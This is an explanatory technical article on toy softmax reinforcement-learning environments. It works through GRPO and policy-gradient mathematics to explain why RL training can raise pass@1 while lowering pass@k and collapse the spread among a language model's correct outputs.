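# Toy softmax environments as tests of how reinforcement learning changes language models

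## What a toy softmax environment is and why researchers use one

A toy softmax environment is a very small reinforcement-learning problem for studying how training changes a language model. It consists of a list of possible outputs, a few of which the experimenter marks as correct, and a rule, called the policy, that gives each output a probability. There is no text, and usually no question to answer. Researchers train the policy with the algorithms that laboratories use on language models, and they can see the exact probability of every output after each step. They built most of these environments because of one puzzling result.

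### The puzzle

After learning to predict text, many language models are trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a mathematics or programming problem, an automatic checker (the verifier) tests the result, and the attempt earns a reward of 1 if it passes and 0 if it fails. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make rewarded attempts more likely. Researchers track progress with pass@1, the probability that a single attempt is correct, and pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent attempts is correct. To estimate pass@k, they draw n attempts, count the c correct ones, and compute the probability that k attempts picked at random from the n include at least one correct one, which is $1-\binom{n-c}{k}/\binom{n}{k}$.

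Reinforcement learning can raise a model's pass@1 while lowering its pass@k at large k. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared trained models with their base models. The trained models did better at k = 1, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters led its trained version by about 9% at k = 128. *Rewarding the Unlikely* (He, Fried and Welleck, 2025) found the same pattern in formal theorem proving, where a proof checker rules out lucky guesses: training raised pass@1 through pass@16 but left the model below its base at the largest values of k. In *F-GRPO* (Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues, 2026), a 7-billion-parameter model's average pass@1 over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 10.9% to 37.3%, while its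 average pass@256 fell from 70.5% to 64.1%.

Much of the loss in pass@256 can come late in training, after pass@1 has nearly stopped improving. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), pass@1 rose only from 37.3% to 37.7% between the fifth and twentieth pass through the training data, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. During training, the model began to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it stopped solving a larger number that the base model had solved.

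The effect is real, though less general than the early plots suggested. In *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, Yang (2026) re-tested nine public models at the response-length limits used in earlier work. Only one met a proper statistical criterion for a crossover, and only narrowly. It no longer met the criterion after a correction for the number of tests. The length limit distorts the comparison because base models write longer responses, and a response cut off at the limit counts as wrong. With a generous limit and 1,060 fresh competition problems, two 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their base, starting somewhere between 11 and 63 attempts, while two 7-billion-parameter models showed no statistically supported loss. Yang also trained four models from a single base under controlled conditions. All four fell behind it near 200 attempts and stayed behind up to 4,096.

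### Why the cause is hard to see in a language model

The usual explanation is loss of variety. If a problem has several correct solutions, training might concentrate probability on one of them, and extra attempts would then mostly repeat it. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026) argue for this explanation in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*. They used a toy environment because the process is "difficult to observe directly" in a large model.

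A response can run to thousands of tokens, the word fragments that a model produces one at a time, so researchers can't list every possible response and add up the probabilities. They have to sample instead. Training often draws only eight attempts per problem, so, as Chen and colleagues point out, the observed success rate can only be 0/8, 1/8 and so on. If a model solves one problem 3% of the time and another 0.1% of the time, all eight attempts will fail 78% of the time on the first and 99% of the time on the second, so the samples barely distinguish the two problems. With 256 attempts, the model would almost certainly solve the easier problem at least once, but would have only a 23% chance of solving the harder one.

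The correct responses are unknown as well. A verifier can check a given response, but it cannot list all the responses that would pass. Lochab and colleagues acknowledge that for a real model they know neither how many correct responses there are nor the exact share of each, so they estimate the shares from the few correct attempts in a batch. It is also unclear what should count as one response. Two proofs that differ only by a comma are different strings, which is presumably why their theory treats an "output" as a cluster of solutions that use the same strategy.

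A language model also uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update on one problem shifts the probabilities on others. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) defines the coupling between two prompts as the inner product of the gradients of their success probabilities. If it is negative, a small gradient step that improves one prompt makes the other worse. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) reports that such interference grew during training as pass@256 fell, and proposes it as the likely cause. A drop in a real model's pass@256 could therefore come from lost variety within each problem, from interference between problems, or from a mixture of the two that sampling cannot separate.

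### The parts of the toy

In the toy the outputs are simply numbered from 1 to n, and the list is short enough to store. The experimenter chooses the correct set C. The reward is deterministic: R(y) = 1 if output y belongs to C, and 0 otherwise. Lochab and colleagues use 20 outputs with 3 correct ones; Plyusov and colleagues use 128,000 with 10,000 correct. Each output y has an adjustable score, its logit $z_y$, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

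$$\pi(y)=\frac{e^{z_y}}{\sum_{j} e^{z_j}}$$

Raising one logit makes that output more likely and every other output less likely, because the probabilities must add up to 1. In a tabular policy, every output has its own logit, and this constraint is the only link between outputs. The experimenter chooses the update rule and the starting logits, which stand in for the preferences a language model has from earlier training.

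Because all the probabilities are available, two quantities that are out of reach in a language model become simple sums. The correct mass Z is the total probability of the correct outputs. The within-correct distribution q describes how they divide that mass among themselves:

$$Z=\sum_{y\in C}\pi(y),\qquad q(y)=\frac{\pi(y)}{Z}\ \text{ for } y\in C$$

The spread of q is its entropy, here given as a share of the largest possible value, so that 100% means an even division among the |C| correct outputs and 0% means that one output has everything:

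$$\text{within-correct entropy}=\frac{-\sum_{y\in C}q(y)\log q(y)}{\log |C|}$$

Suppose there are ten outputs, two of them correct. One correct output has logit 1, and the other nine outputs have logit 0. The softmax gives the favoured correct output a probability of 0.232 and each of the others 0.085. The total probability of a correct output, Z, is then 0.317. The distribution within the correct outputs, q, is 73% to 27%, and its entropy is 84% of the maximum. "Collapse" means that q concentrates on one or a few correct outputs and its entropy falls towards zero.

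### From rewards to updates

Training tries to maximise the expected reward. In the toy that is Z itself, since each correct output contributes its probability times 1 and each wrong output contributes nothing. A policy-gradient method moves the logits in the direction that raises the expected reward fastest, and it finds that direction from an average over the policy's own outputs:

$$\nabla Z=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[(R(y)-b)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\big]$$

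The term $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ is the change in the logits that makes output y more likely. For a softmax, it equals 1 − π(y) on y's own logit and −π(j) on the logit of every other output j. The baseline b is a reference level for the reward, and the difference R(y) − b is the advantage. A constant baseline doesn't change the average update, because $\nabla\log\pi(y)$ averages to zero over the policy, but it does change the update from a single sample. With b = 0, sampling a wrong output has no effect. With b between 0 and 1, sampling a correct output raises its logit and sampling a wrong one lowers its logit.

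In a toy environment, researchers can run both exact updates, which average over every output in the list, and sampled updates, which average over a few randomly drawn outputs. Only sampled updates are feasible for a language model. If an effect appears with sampled updates but not with exact ones from the same starting point, sampling caused it.

Most of the work on this puzzle uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which gets its baseline from the samples themselves. For each prompt it draws a group of N outputs, subtracts the group's mean reward from each reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation:

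$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_N)}$$

In practice programmers add a tiny constant to the denominator so that it is never zero. Full GRPO also clips large changes in probability and may add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. With rewards of 0 and 1, the advantage of a correct output works out as the square root of the number of wrong outputs divided by the number of correct ones, a form that appears in *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026). For a group of four:

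| Correct outputs in the group | Advantage of each correct output | Advantage of each wrong output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none present | 0 |
| 1 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | none present |

The top and bottom rows are dead groups. When all four outputs fail (mean reward 0) or all four succeed (mean reward 1), every reward equals the mean, so the advantages are zero. GRPO then multiplies each sample's gradient by zero, and the logits don't change. This is true whether the four successes are different correct outputs or the same one four times. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation doesn't help, because the numerator is already zero. Only an extra term in the objective, such as a drift penalty or an entropy bonus, can still move the policy on a dead group.

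A group is dead with probability $Z^N+(1-Z)^N$. For groups of four, this is 23% in the ten-output example and 81% at Z = 0.05 or Z = 0.95. Dead groups are common in real training too. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports that 69% of 800 logged groups of four in one run were dead. The rate is generally higher than the formula gives for the average success rate, because prompts differ in difficulty. If half the prompts in a training set are trivial and half are hopeless, the average success rate is 50%, but nearly all the groups are dead.

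### What pass@k depends on

On a single prompt, one attempt misses the correct set with probability 1 − Z, and k independent attempts all miss with probability $(1-Z)^k$. So

$$\text{pass@}k=1-(1-Z)^k$$

and q does not appear. In the ten-output example pass@8 is 95.3%. Now move all the correct mass onto the favoured output and leave the total alone. The within-correct entropy falls from 84% to zero, and pass@8 is still 95.3%. Collapse cannot lower pass@k on the prompt where it happens.

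Training for pass@1 and training for pass@k also don't conflict on a single prompt. Barakat and colleagues note that the gradient of pass@k is the gradient of pass@1 (Z) multiplied by $k(1-Z)^{k-1}$, which is never negative, so both point the same way. Liu (2026), in *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR*, concludes that if every prompt in a toy environment has its own tabular policy and training follows the exact gradient in very small steps, pass@k never falls on any prompt for any k. Sampled updates from finite groups can make it fall, but only temporarily, according to Liu.

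This complicates the loss-of-variety explanation. Lochab and colleagues attribute worse pass@k to the collapse of q, but Z stays high throughout their toy environment, so pass@k computed there would stay high too. Their argument needs another premise linking a collapsed q to a lower Z elsewhere.

Sharing strategy probabilities across prompts can make pass@1 rise while pass@8 falls. For example, a policy might choose among three strategies with the same probabilities on two prompts. Strategies A and B both solve prompt 1, only B solves prompt 2, and C solves neither. A starts with probability 0.30, B with 0.20 and C with 0.50. Training then concentrates on A, changing the probabilities to 0.93, 0.02 and 0.05. This collapse is harmless on prompt 1, where the success rate Z rises from 0.50 to 0.95, but on prompt 2, Z falls from 0.20 to 0.02. Averaged over both prompts, pass@1 rises from 35%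 to 49% while pass@8 falls from 91% to 57%. Liu proves a general version of this result. If each strategy is the only one that solves some of the prompts, every update that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one prompt.

Diversity among correct outputs would also matter if conditions changed after training. Suppose one of three equally likely correct outputs stops working. A policy that divides its probability evenly among them (Z = 1) keeps two thirds of its correct mass, while a fully collapsed policy loses all of it if its one output fails and none otherwise. Lochab and colleagues prove that an even division keeps the most correct mass in the worst case. The published pass@k comparisons don't test this kind of robustness, because they don't disable any solutions.

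Pass@k can also fall without a collapse of q. Plyusov and colleagues trained a model on mazes with only one accepted action sequence each, so there were no alternative solutions to lose, and pass@k still declined during training. In the real models that Yang examined, the loss at large k came from the 2% to 3% of prompts that the base model could sometimes solve and the trained model never did. The base model solved each of two competition problems in 14 of 128 attempts; after training, the model solved one of them 105 times and the other never. On prompts it no longer solved, the trained model usually repeated one wrong answer. Its outputs did become less varied, but within-correct entropy does not measure this loss because the probability had moved out of the correct set altogether.

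## What the exact update does when several outputs are correct

All correct outputs in a toy environment earn the same reward of 1. But if one correct output starts out more probable than another, the exact policy-gradient update, which has no sampling noise, widens its lead at every step.

### Why the leader pulls ahead

In a tabular policy with no baseline, the gradient of Z for a logit $z_i$ is the sum of $\pi_i R_i(1-\pi_i)$ from output i itself and $-\pi_j R_j\pi_i$ from each other output j. Multiplying that sum by a step size η gives the exact update:

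$$\Delta z_i=\eta\,\pi_i\,(R_i-Z)$$

A correct output's logit rises by $\eta\pi_i(1-Z)$, and a wrong output's logit falls by $\eta\pi_i Z$. The factor $\pi_i$ comes from averaging over the policy's outputs, so an output that the policy rarely produces has little weight, even if it is correct.

The logarithm of the ratio between two probabilities is the difference between their logits. For two correct outputs, it changes in one step by

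$$\Delta\log\frac{\pi_1}{\pi_2}=\eta\,(1-Z)\,(\pi_1-\pi_2)$$

This drift is positive whenever output 1 is the more probable of the two, so its relative advantage grows. If they are equally probable, the drift is zero and they stay equal. The factor 1 − Z shrinks the drift as the policy becomes accurate, which slows the decline of the weaker outputs but doesn't prevent it.

To see why, let the steps become very small, so that the logits change continuously over a training time t. Write S for the sum of $e^{z_j}$ over all outputs, so that $\pi_i=e^{z_i}/S$. For any correct output,

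$$\frac{dz_i}{dt}=\frac{e^{z_i}}{S}(1-Z)\quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{d}{dt}e^{-z_i}=-\frac{1-Z}{S}$$

The right-hand side is the same for every correct output. The difference $e^{-z_2}-e^{-z_1}$ between any two of them therefore stays constant throughout training.

That constant determines how the correct outputs eventually share the probability. The changes to the logits in each step add up to zero, so the sum of the logits is fixed. As Z approaches 1, the leading correct logit must move infinitely far above all the wrong ones, and with a fixed sum it can do that only by going to infinity. Then $e^{-z_1}$ goes to zero and $e^{-z_2}$ approaches the constant difference between them, so output 2's logit approaches a finite limit and its share of the correct mass goes to zero. In the limit, the correct output that started with the highest logit has all the probability, and outputs that tie exactly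 for the lead share it equally.

Published convergence theory mostly concerns Z. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (Mei, Xiao and colleagues, 2020) proves that under this update the shortfall in expected reward, here 1 − Z, shrinks at least as fast as a constant divided by the number of steps. When several outputs tie for the highest reward, the proof tracks only the sum of their probabilities, so it guarantees that the policy becomes accurate regardless of what happens to q. *Dr Jekyll and Mr Hyde* (2021) proves a convergence rate only for problems with a unique optimal policy, and expresses doubt that the one earlier rate for softmax policies covers problems with several. According to the paper, the difficulty is that training can commit to one optimal action at the expense of another. With a single prompt and rewards of 0 and 1, the constant difference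 describes exactly how that happens.

### A worked example

The numbers in this example come from solving the equations above, not from a published experiment. Suppose there are 20 outputs. Three are correct, with probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, and the other 17 share the remaining 0.3 equally. If the starting logits are the logarithms of these probabilities, $e^{-z}$ starts at 2.5, 5 and 10 for the three correct outputs. During training, $e^{-z}$ for the second output stays 2.5 above that of the first, and for the third it stays 7.5 above. When $e^{-z}$ for the first output has fallen to x, the three outputs share the correct probability mass in the proportions 1/x, 1/(x + 2.5) and 1/(x + 7.5).

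| Z | Probabilities of the three correct outputs | Within-correct distribution q | Within-correct entropy | Steps taken at η = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 0.400, 0.200, 0.100 | 0.57, 0.29, 0.14 | 87% | 0 |
| 0.90 | 0.726, 0.126, 0.048 | 0.81, 0.14, 0.05 | 55% | about 160 |
| 0.98 | 0.936, 0.033, 0.011 | 0.95, 0.03, 0.01 | 19% | about 650 |

The third output loses probability from the first step, although it is correct and its logit is rising. Its logit rises by 0.003 while the leading output's rises by 0.012, and because the probabilities must add up to 1, the smaller rise leaves it with less probability. The second output's probability barely moves at first and then declines too. By the time Z reaches 0.90, the leading output has gained 0.33, but the wrong outputs have lost only 0.20. The remaining 0.13 came from the other two correct outputs.

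The last column shows that going from 90% to 98% accuracy takes about three times as many steps as going from 70% to 90%. Within-correct entropy falls by more than half between 90% and 98%, so a run that stopped at 90% would look only moderately collapsed.

### From the exact update to GRPO

In a GRPO group of N samples, let $N_y$ be the number of times output y appears and $A_y$ the advantage of each copy. Summed over the group, the logit of y changes by $\eta(N_yA_y-\pi_y\sum_i A_i)$. The advantages in a group sum to zero, so the second term vanishes:

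$$\Delta z_y=\eta\,N_y\,A_y$$

(Implementations that average over the group divide this by N.) In the worked example, a group of four might contain two copies of the leader, one copy of the second correct output and one wrong output. Each correct sample then has an advantage of +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73. The leader's logit rises by 1.15η, the second output's rises by 0.58η, and the wrong output's falls by 1.73η. The third correct output was not sampled, which happens in 66% of groups of four, so its logit does not change. At η = 0.1 it still loses about 5% of its probability, because the logits of more likely outputs rose.

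The cancellation depends on the baseline. With a fixed baseline, the advantages usually don't sum to zero, so the logits of unsampled outputs also move. They go down after a group that did better than the baseline and up after one that did worse.

On average, the GRPO step points in the same direction as the exact update. If c of the N samples are correct, each correct sample has advantage $A^+=\sqrt{(N-c)/c}$, and about $c\,q(y)$ of them are copies of y. The expected change in the logit of a correct output is therefore

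$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta z_y]=\eta\,q(y)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\sqrt{c(N-c)}\big]$$

For a wrong output, the expression has a minus sign, and the output's share of the wrong mass replaces q(y). The exact update has the same form, with Z(1 − Z) in place of the expected square root, so dividing by the standard deviation changes the speed of training but not the path. With small steps, the expected update produces the same q at each value of Z as in the table above, but after a different number of steps. Individual runs scatter around that path, and sampling can break a tie that the exact update would preserve.

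How much faster GRPO moves than the exact update depends on the group size. With groups of four, GRPO's expected step per sample is 1.6 times the exact step at Z = 0.70 and 1.7 times at Z = 0.98. With very large groups, the factors are 2.2 and 7.1, so the late stages, where much of the collapse happens, pass much faster.

Lochab and colleagues also derive the $N_yA^+$ contribution, and give the expected drift between two correct outputs as $\eta A^+N(\pi_1-\pi_2)$. They treat $A^+$ as a constant, although it falls to zero as correct outputs fill the group. Their formula has the right sign, but the drift doesn't keep growing with the probability gap as they describe. It shrinks towards zero near $Z = 1$, because almost every group then contains only correct outputs and produces no update.

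### Collapse depends on the update rule

The reward alone doesn't produce this drift. A different method of climbing the same objective, starting from the same softmax policy, leaves q untouched.

The ordinary gradient measures the size of a step by how far the logits move. The natural policy gradient measures it by how much the probabilities change. Formally, it looks for a step x that satisfies $Fx=\nabla Z$, where F is the Fisher information matrix. For a softmax, F has the entries of $\operatorname{diag}(\pi)-\pi\pi^\top$. Trying $x_i=R_i-Z$ gives

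$$(Fx)_i=\pi_i(R_i-Z)-\pi_i\sum_j\pi_j(R_j-Z)=\pi_i(R_i-Z)$$

because the sum is zero. That is the ordinary gradient, so x is the solution (adding a constant to every logit would change nothing). The natural step is

$$\Delta z_i=\eta\,(R_i-Z)$$

The factor $\pi_i$ no longer appears, so all correct logits rise by the same amount, $\eta(1-Z)$. Their differences stay fixed, and q never changes. The log-odds of a correct answer, log(Z/(1 − Z)), rise by exactly η per step. In the worked example, Z would rise past 0.98 while within-correct entropy stayed at 87%.

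The effect of the update also depends on the choice of parameters. Suppose the update adjusted the probabilities directly, then corrected them to keep them non-negative and adding up to 1. The gradient of Z would be 1 for every correct output, so each would gain the same absolute amount. The worked example would end at 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, which is more even than at the start. Some algorithms may even favour variety. *Actor-critic is implicitly biased towards high entropy optimal policies* (2021) argues that methods that train a separate estimate of future reward alongside the policy tend to do so.

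### Inverse probability scaling

In *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026) derive the same log-ratio equation as above for arbitrary rewards. They describe a feedback loop in which a slightly more likely outcome gets a larger update, which makes it more likely still. Their mathematics is right, but they go too far in calling collapse inevitable, "independent of the exploration strategy, entropy regularization, or optimization algorithm".

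The natural gradient is a counterexample to the last point. According to the abstract of their paper, the log-ratio of two outcomes evolves linearly in the difference between their rewards. This describes the natural gradient, under which two outcomes with equal rewards do not drift apart. Under the ordinary gradient, equally rewarded outcomes can drift apart, but not at the constant rate that linear growth implies. With rewards of 0 and 1, this drift disappears as Z approaches 1.

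Entropy regularisation is a counterexample too. It adds τ times the policy's entropy to the objective. Mei and colleagues proved that following the exact gradient of this combined objective converges to the policy whose logits are the rewards divided by τ. Outputs with equal rewards therefore end up with equal probabilities, wherever training started. However, wrong outputs keep some probability. In the 20-output example, τ = 0.5 would leave Z at only 0.57, whereas τ = 0.1 would leave it above 0.999.

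The remedy that Sinha and colleagues propose follows directly from the equation. They divide each reward by the current probability of the outcome that earned it, treating that probability as a fixed number when they take the gradient. This cancels the factor $\pi_i$ on the reward. With m correct outputs, the logit of a correct output changes by

$$\Delta z_i=\eta\,(1-m\,\pi_i)$$

and the log-ratio of two correct outputs by $-\eta m(\pi_1-\pi_2)$. The sign has flipped, so the leader loses ground until all the correct outputs are equal. In general, they prove, the policy converges to probabilities proportional to the rewards. Applied to the worked example, the four update rules give very different divisions at the same accuracy:

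| Update rule, at Z = 0.90 | Probabilities of the three correct outputs | Within-correct entropy |
|---|---|---|
| Exact gradient on the logits | 0.726, 0.126, 0.048 | 55% |
| Natural gradient | 0.514, 0.257, 0.129 | 87% |
| Gradient on the probabilities | 0.467, 0.267, 0.167 | 92% |
| Inverse probability scaling | 0.300, 0.300, 0.300 | 100% |

The true probabilities are unknown in practice, so the paper's algorithm, IPS-GRPO, estimates them from each outcome's share of the group. Suppose a group has three copies of one correct outcome and one copy of another, giving estimates of 0.75 and 0.25. GRPO makes no update from this group because all four rewards are equal. IPS-GRPO divides each reward by the estimated probability, which gives 1.33 for each common sample and 4 for the rare one. The update therefore lowers the common outcome's logit and raises the rare one's by the same amount. In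 a tabular policy, a correct outcome that is missing from the group still gets no update of its own.

Sinha and colleagues first tested the method on grids where an agent moves one square at a time and earns a reward that depends on where it stops. The two-dimensional grid has four equally good regions. GRPO converged on one, while IPS-GRPO covered all four and reduced the distance from the target distribution from 0.028 to 0.003. In four dimensions the improvement was much smaller, from 0.00052 to 0.00037.

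A separate grid had two equally rewarded end points, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. GRPO found both early in training but then went to the one with 35 paths nearly 100% of the time, despite an entropy bonus. Choosing evenly among all 42 paths would lead there 83% of the time, so the grid's layout initially favored that end point and training increased the imbalance. IPS-GRPO kept reaching both end points but still concentrated on a few of the paths to each, since it counts end points rather than paths and corrects only the imbalance between end points.

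They also fine-tuned a language model, Gemma-3 with 4 billion parameters, on HypoSpace, a benchmark that asks for hypotheses consistent with a set of observations. Each problem has a finite list of valid answers, so one can measure the fraction of the list that a model's samples recover:

| HypoSpace task | GRPO | IPS-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit intervention data | 16.0% | 43.9% |
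| Block structures that fit a view from above | 31.6% | 90.0% |
| Boolean expressions that fit input–output pairs | 9.5% | 60.7% |

These gains are large, and they are what we would expect from the equation. They are weaker evidence that the equation explains GRPO's poor coverage. Recovery depends on Z as well as on q, and a method that rewards rare answers could help regardless of what made them rare.

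The results also depend heavily on settings. On the causal task, recovery with groups of four was 17.6%, barely above ordinary GRPO's 16.0% in the main comparison. It reached 43.9% with groups of 16, dropped to 25.6% with 32, and rose to 42.2% with 64, all with estimated probabilities floored at 0.2 to keep the scaled rewards from getting too large. Sinha and colleagues attribute the variation to a trade-off between accurate estimates and stable updates, but such a trade-off would not obviously produce a dip at 32.

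A further test used a small model that generates molecules, which were scored for predicted binding to a viral protein, drug-likeness and ease of synthesis. IPS-GRPO found 7,371 distinct high-scoring molecules, while the established method, REINVENT, found 5,695. On a more restrictive task, IPS-GRPO found 1,478 and REINVENT found 1. Because IPS-GRPO replaced REINVENT's whole learning rule, this comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the scaling.

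### The entropy identity and language models

Researchers who train language models usually track the entropy of the whole policy, since they cannot compute q. A short formula connects it to the update. For a softmax policy, a small change in the logits changes the entropy H by minus the covariance between log π and the logit changes. Substituting the exact update, with advantage A = R − Z, gives

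$$\Delta H\approx-\eta\,\operatorname{Cov}_{y\sim\pi}\big(\log\pi(y),\ \pi(y)A(y)\big)$$

*The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models* (Cui, Zhang et al., 2025) uses this relation to explain why entropy collapses in training, and *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (Ba, Zheng et al., 2026) writes it out for the tabular case. When likely outputs tend to be good, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. When a rare output has a high advantage, reinforcing it can raise entropy. At the start of the worked example, the covariance is 0.071, so entropy falls from 2.13 by 0.071η per step.

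H can fall without q collapsing. The total entropy has three parts: uncertainty about whether the output will be correct, the spread among correct outputs weighted by Z, and the spread among wrong outputs weighted by 1 − Z. In the example, the 17 wrong outputs contribute 0.85 of the 2.13, more than the three correct outputs do, and any successful training removes that part. For the natural gradient, the identity has A in place of πA, the covariance at the start is 0.57, and total entropy falls while q stays the same.

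Cui and colleagues trained 11 base language models for 2,400 gradient steps each and found that, on average, the first 200 steps accounted for 73% of the entropy loss and 76% of the performance gain. They fitted performance as $R=-a\,e^{H}+b$, where $H$ is entropy and $a$ and $b$ are constants for each model. They concluded that models gain reward by losing entropy and stop improving when none is left. They also reported that the covariance term and the observed entropy changes "matched exactly".

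Jin, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models*, did not find such a match. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model, under five settings, and the rank correlations between each version of the covariance and the change in entropy were generally small. They suspect the optimiser is the reason, because the derivation assumes plain gradient steps, but language models are usually trained with AdamW, which rescales each parameter's step according to its recent gradients.

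The toy gives some reason to take that explanation seriously, because on a tabular policy with exact gradients, AdamW would at first move every correct logit by about the same amount, whatever its probability, much as the natural gradient does. Shared parameters are another possible cause, and Jin and colleagues did not test either one separately.

Their other results are evidence against a fixed trade-off between entropy and reward. Adding an entropy bonus whenever entropy fell below its starting level left the trained model with an entropy of 0.31, compared with 0.018 under ordinary GRPO. Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks was about the same (45.4% against 45.0%), and pass@64 was higher (73.8% against 71.3%). Higher accuracy did not require the loss of entropy, just as Z can rise in the toy environment without q changing.

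Jin and colleagues also tested a prediction about which samples cause the loss. A positive advantage raises the probability of whatever the model sampled, which is mostly what was already likely, so positive advantages should drive entropy down and negative ones should hold it up. They trained one model only on tokens with non-negative advantages and another only on tokens with non-positive advantages:

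| Training signal | Final entropy | Average accuracy | Average pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | not reported | 20.4% | 68.4% |
| Ordinary GRPO | 0.018 | 45.0% | 71.3% |
| Non-negative advantages only | 0.015 | 42.3% | 67.7% |
| Non-positive advantages only | 0.88 | 42.7% | 73.5% |

The prediction held for total entropy, but the toy environment gives a different result for q. A wrong sample lowers its own logit and raises every other logit in proportion to that output's probability, so the leading correct output's logit rises more than those of the other correct outputs. In GRPO's expected update, correct samples account for a share 1 − Z of the drift between two correct outputs and wrong samples for a share Z, so at Z = 0.70 wrong samples cause 70% of the drift. Training a tabular policy on negative advantages alone would slow the collapse of q, but the leading correct output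 would still pull ahead.

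## Twenty outputs, three of them correct

The equations above average over all of a policy's possible outputs, but real training uses only a few samples at a time. Lochab and colleagues built a toy environment to follow GRPO's sampled updates on a policy whose probabilities they could read exactly. The policy is a tabular softmax over 20 outputs, 3 of them correct. Each of the 17 wrong outputs starts with a weight of 0.01 before normalisation, and the weights of the three correct outputs start in one of three ratios. They trained the policy for 300 steps, with five random seeds for each ratio.

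| Starting ratio | Within-correct entropy at the start | At the end | Winning output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:2:1 (skewed) | 87% | about 16% | the initial leader in all five runs |
| 1.5:1.2:1 (mild skew) | 99% | about 32% | the initial leader in all five runs |
| 1:1:1 (even) | 100% | collapse in every run | one output three times, the other two once each |

The total probability of correct outputs stayed high in all 15 runs while the policy collapsed onto one correct output. An entropy of 16% means the most likely correct output has about 96% of that total, and 32% means it has about 90%. The paper doesn't report the toy's group size or learning rate, so we can't use the number of steps to estimate how fast a language model would collapse.

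### The four stages

Lochab and colleagues describe collapse as a cycle of sampling bias, gradient amplification, diverging ratios and irreversible loss, but the evidence is stronger for some of these stages than for others.

Sampling bias means that more likely outputs appear more often in a group. In a group of N samples, an output y with probability π(y) appears Nπ(y) times on average. The counts in the toy matched this, as expected from the definition of sampling from a policy.

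An output with three copies in a group gets three times the update of an output with one. This effect, called gradient amplification, follows from the GRPO update derived earlier. The paper's evidence for it is a plot of p(1 − p) that marks the starting probabilities of the three correct outputs, so the effect is derived rather than measured.

The ratios between correct outputs tested the theory, and the results were consistent with it. The log-ratio between the leader and the weaker correct outputs rose steadily during training. For the irreversible loss, the paper shows q at five points between step 0 and step 299. By the end, almost all the probability on correct outputs had moved to the leader.

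Lochab and colleagues compare the process to a Pólya urn, in which someone repeatedly draws a ball and puts it back with another of the same colour, but the comparison understates the effect. In the classic urn, a colour with twice as many balls gains twice as many on average, so the expected proportions never change and every colour keeps some share in the long run. In the toy, an output with twice the probability gets twice the addition to its logit, which multiplies its probability by a larger factor, so the proportions drift towards the leading output.

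### Drift and sampling noise

The two skewed starts can't show that sampling causes collapse, because they also collapse under the exact update. If 4:2:1 means weights of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1, the correct outputs start with a total probability of 0.80. Solving the exact equations then gives a within-correct entropy of 16% once Z reaches 0.99. With the same total weight, the mild skew reaches 32% at almost the same accuracy, so sampling noise isn't needed to explain the reported figures.

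Only the even start isolates the effect of sampling noise. The exact update would keep the three correct outputs equally likely, so any difference between them must come from the samples. All five runs collapsed, with one correct output winning three runs and the other two winning one each. If each output had an equal chance of winning, a split like this would occur in about a quarter of such experiments, so it is not evidence of a bias toward any of them.

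Suppose the three correct outputs are tied, and a group of eight samples contains three copies of the first, two of the second, one of the third and two wrong answers. Each correct sample has an advantage of 0.58, so with a step size of 0.1 the three logits rise by 0.17, 0.12 and 0.06. Later updates will now favour the first output on average, but only weakly. In another group with six correct samples, the log-ratio between the first and third outputs would rise by 0.013 on average, with a random variation of about 0.12. With these settings, a lead that small would often reverse, and luck over many steps would decide which output wins. Lochab and colleagues, by contrast, write that GRPO amplifies whichever output was over-represented in the first batch.

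The formal argument for tie-breaking also has a gap. It assumes that each of m correct outputs has probability 1/m, and shows that their counts in a group will usually be unequal. But such a policy never produces a wrong output, so every output in a group gets the same reward and GRPO makes no update. Unequal counts break a tie only if the group also contains a wrong output, as some groups in the toy environment do.

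The mildly skewed case lies between the other two. The leading solution starts at 41%, against 32% and 27% for the others, so noise could in principle overturn its lead. It won all five runs. If each solution's chance of winning equaled its starting share, that would happen about 1% of the time, so the drift clearly matters. But five wins out of five are still compatible with a true win rate as low as 55%, so the paper's word "deterministically" is too strong. Pretrained models are unlikely to start with exact ties, so drift probably matters more than tie-breaking for them, and noise matters most where the leading solutions start close together.

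### Whether the loss is irreversible

According to Lochab and colleagues, a correct output whose probability falls far below 1/N receives "effectively zero gradient signal and cannot recover". How close the signal is to zero depends on how small the probability is. In groups of N = 8, an output with probability 0.001 appears about once in 125 steps and has a 91% chance of appearing at least once in a 300-step run. In the skewed runs, the two weaker outputs together still had about 4% of the probability on correct outputs at the end, so at least one of them would appear in more than a quarter of groups.

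Even when a rare correct output is sampled, its group produces no update if the other seven samples are also correct. At Z = 0.98 this happens 87% of the time, so the output with probability 0.001 appears in a group that produces an update only about once in 950 steps.

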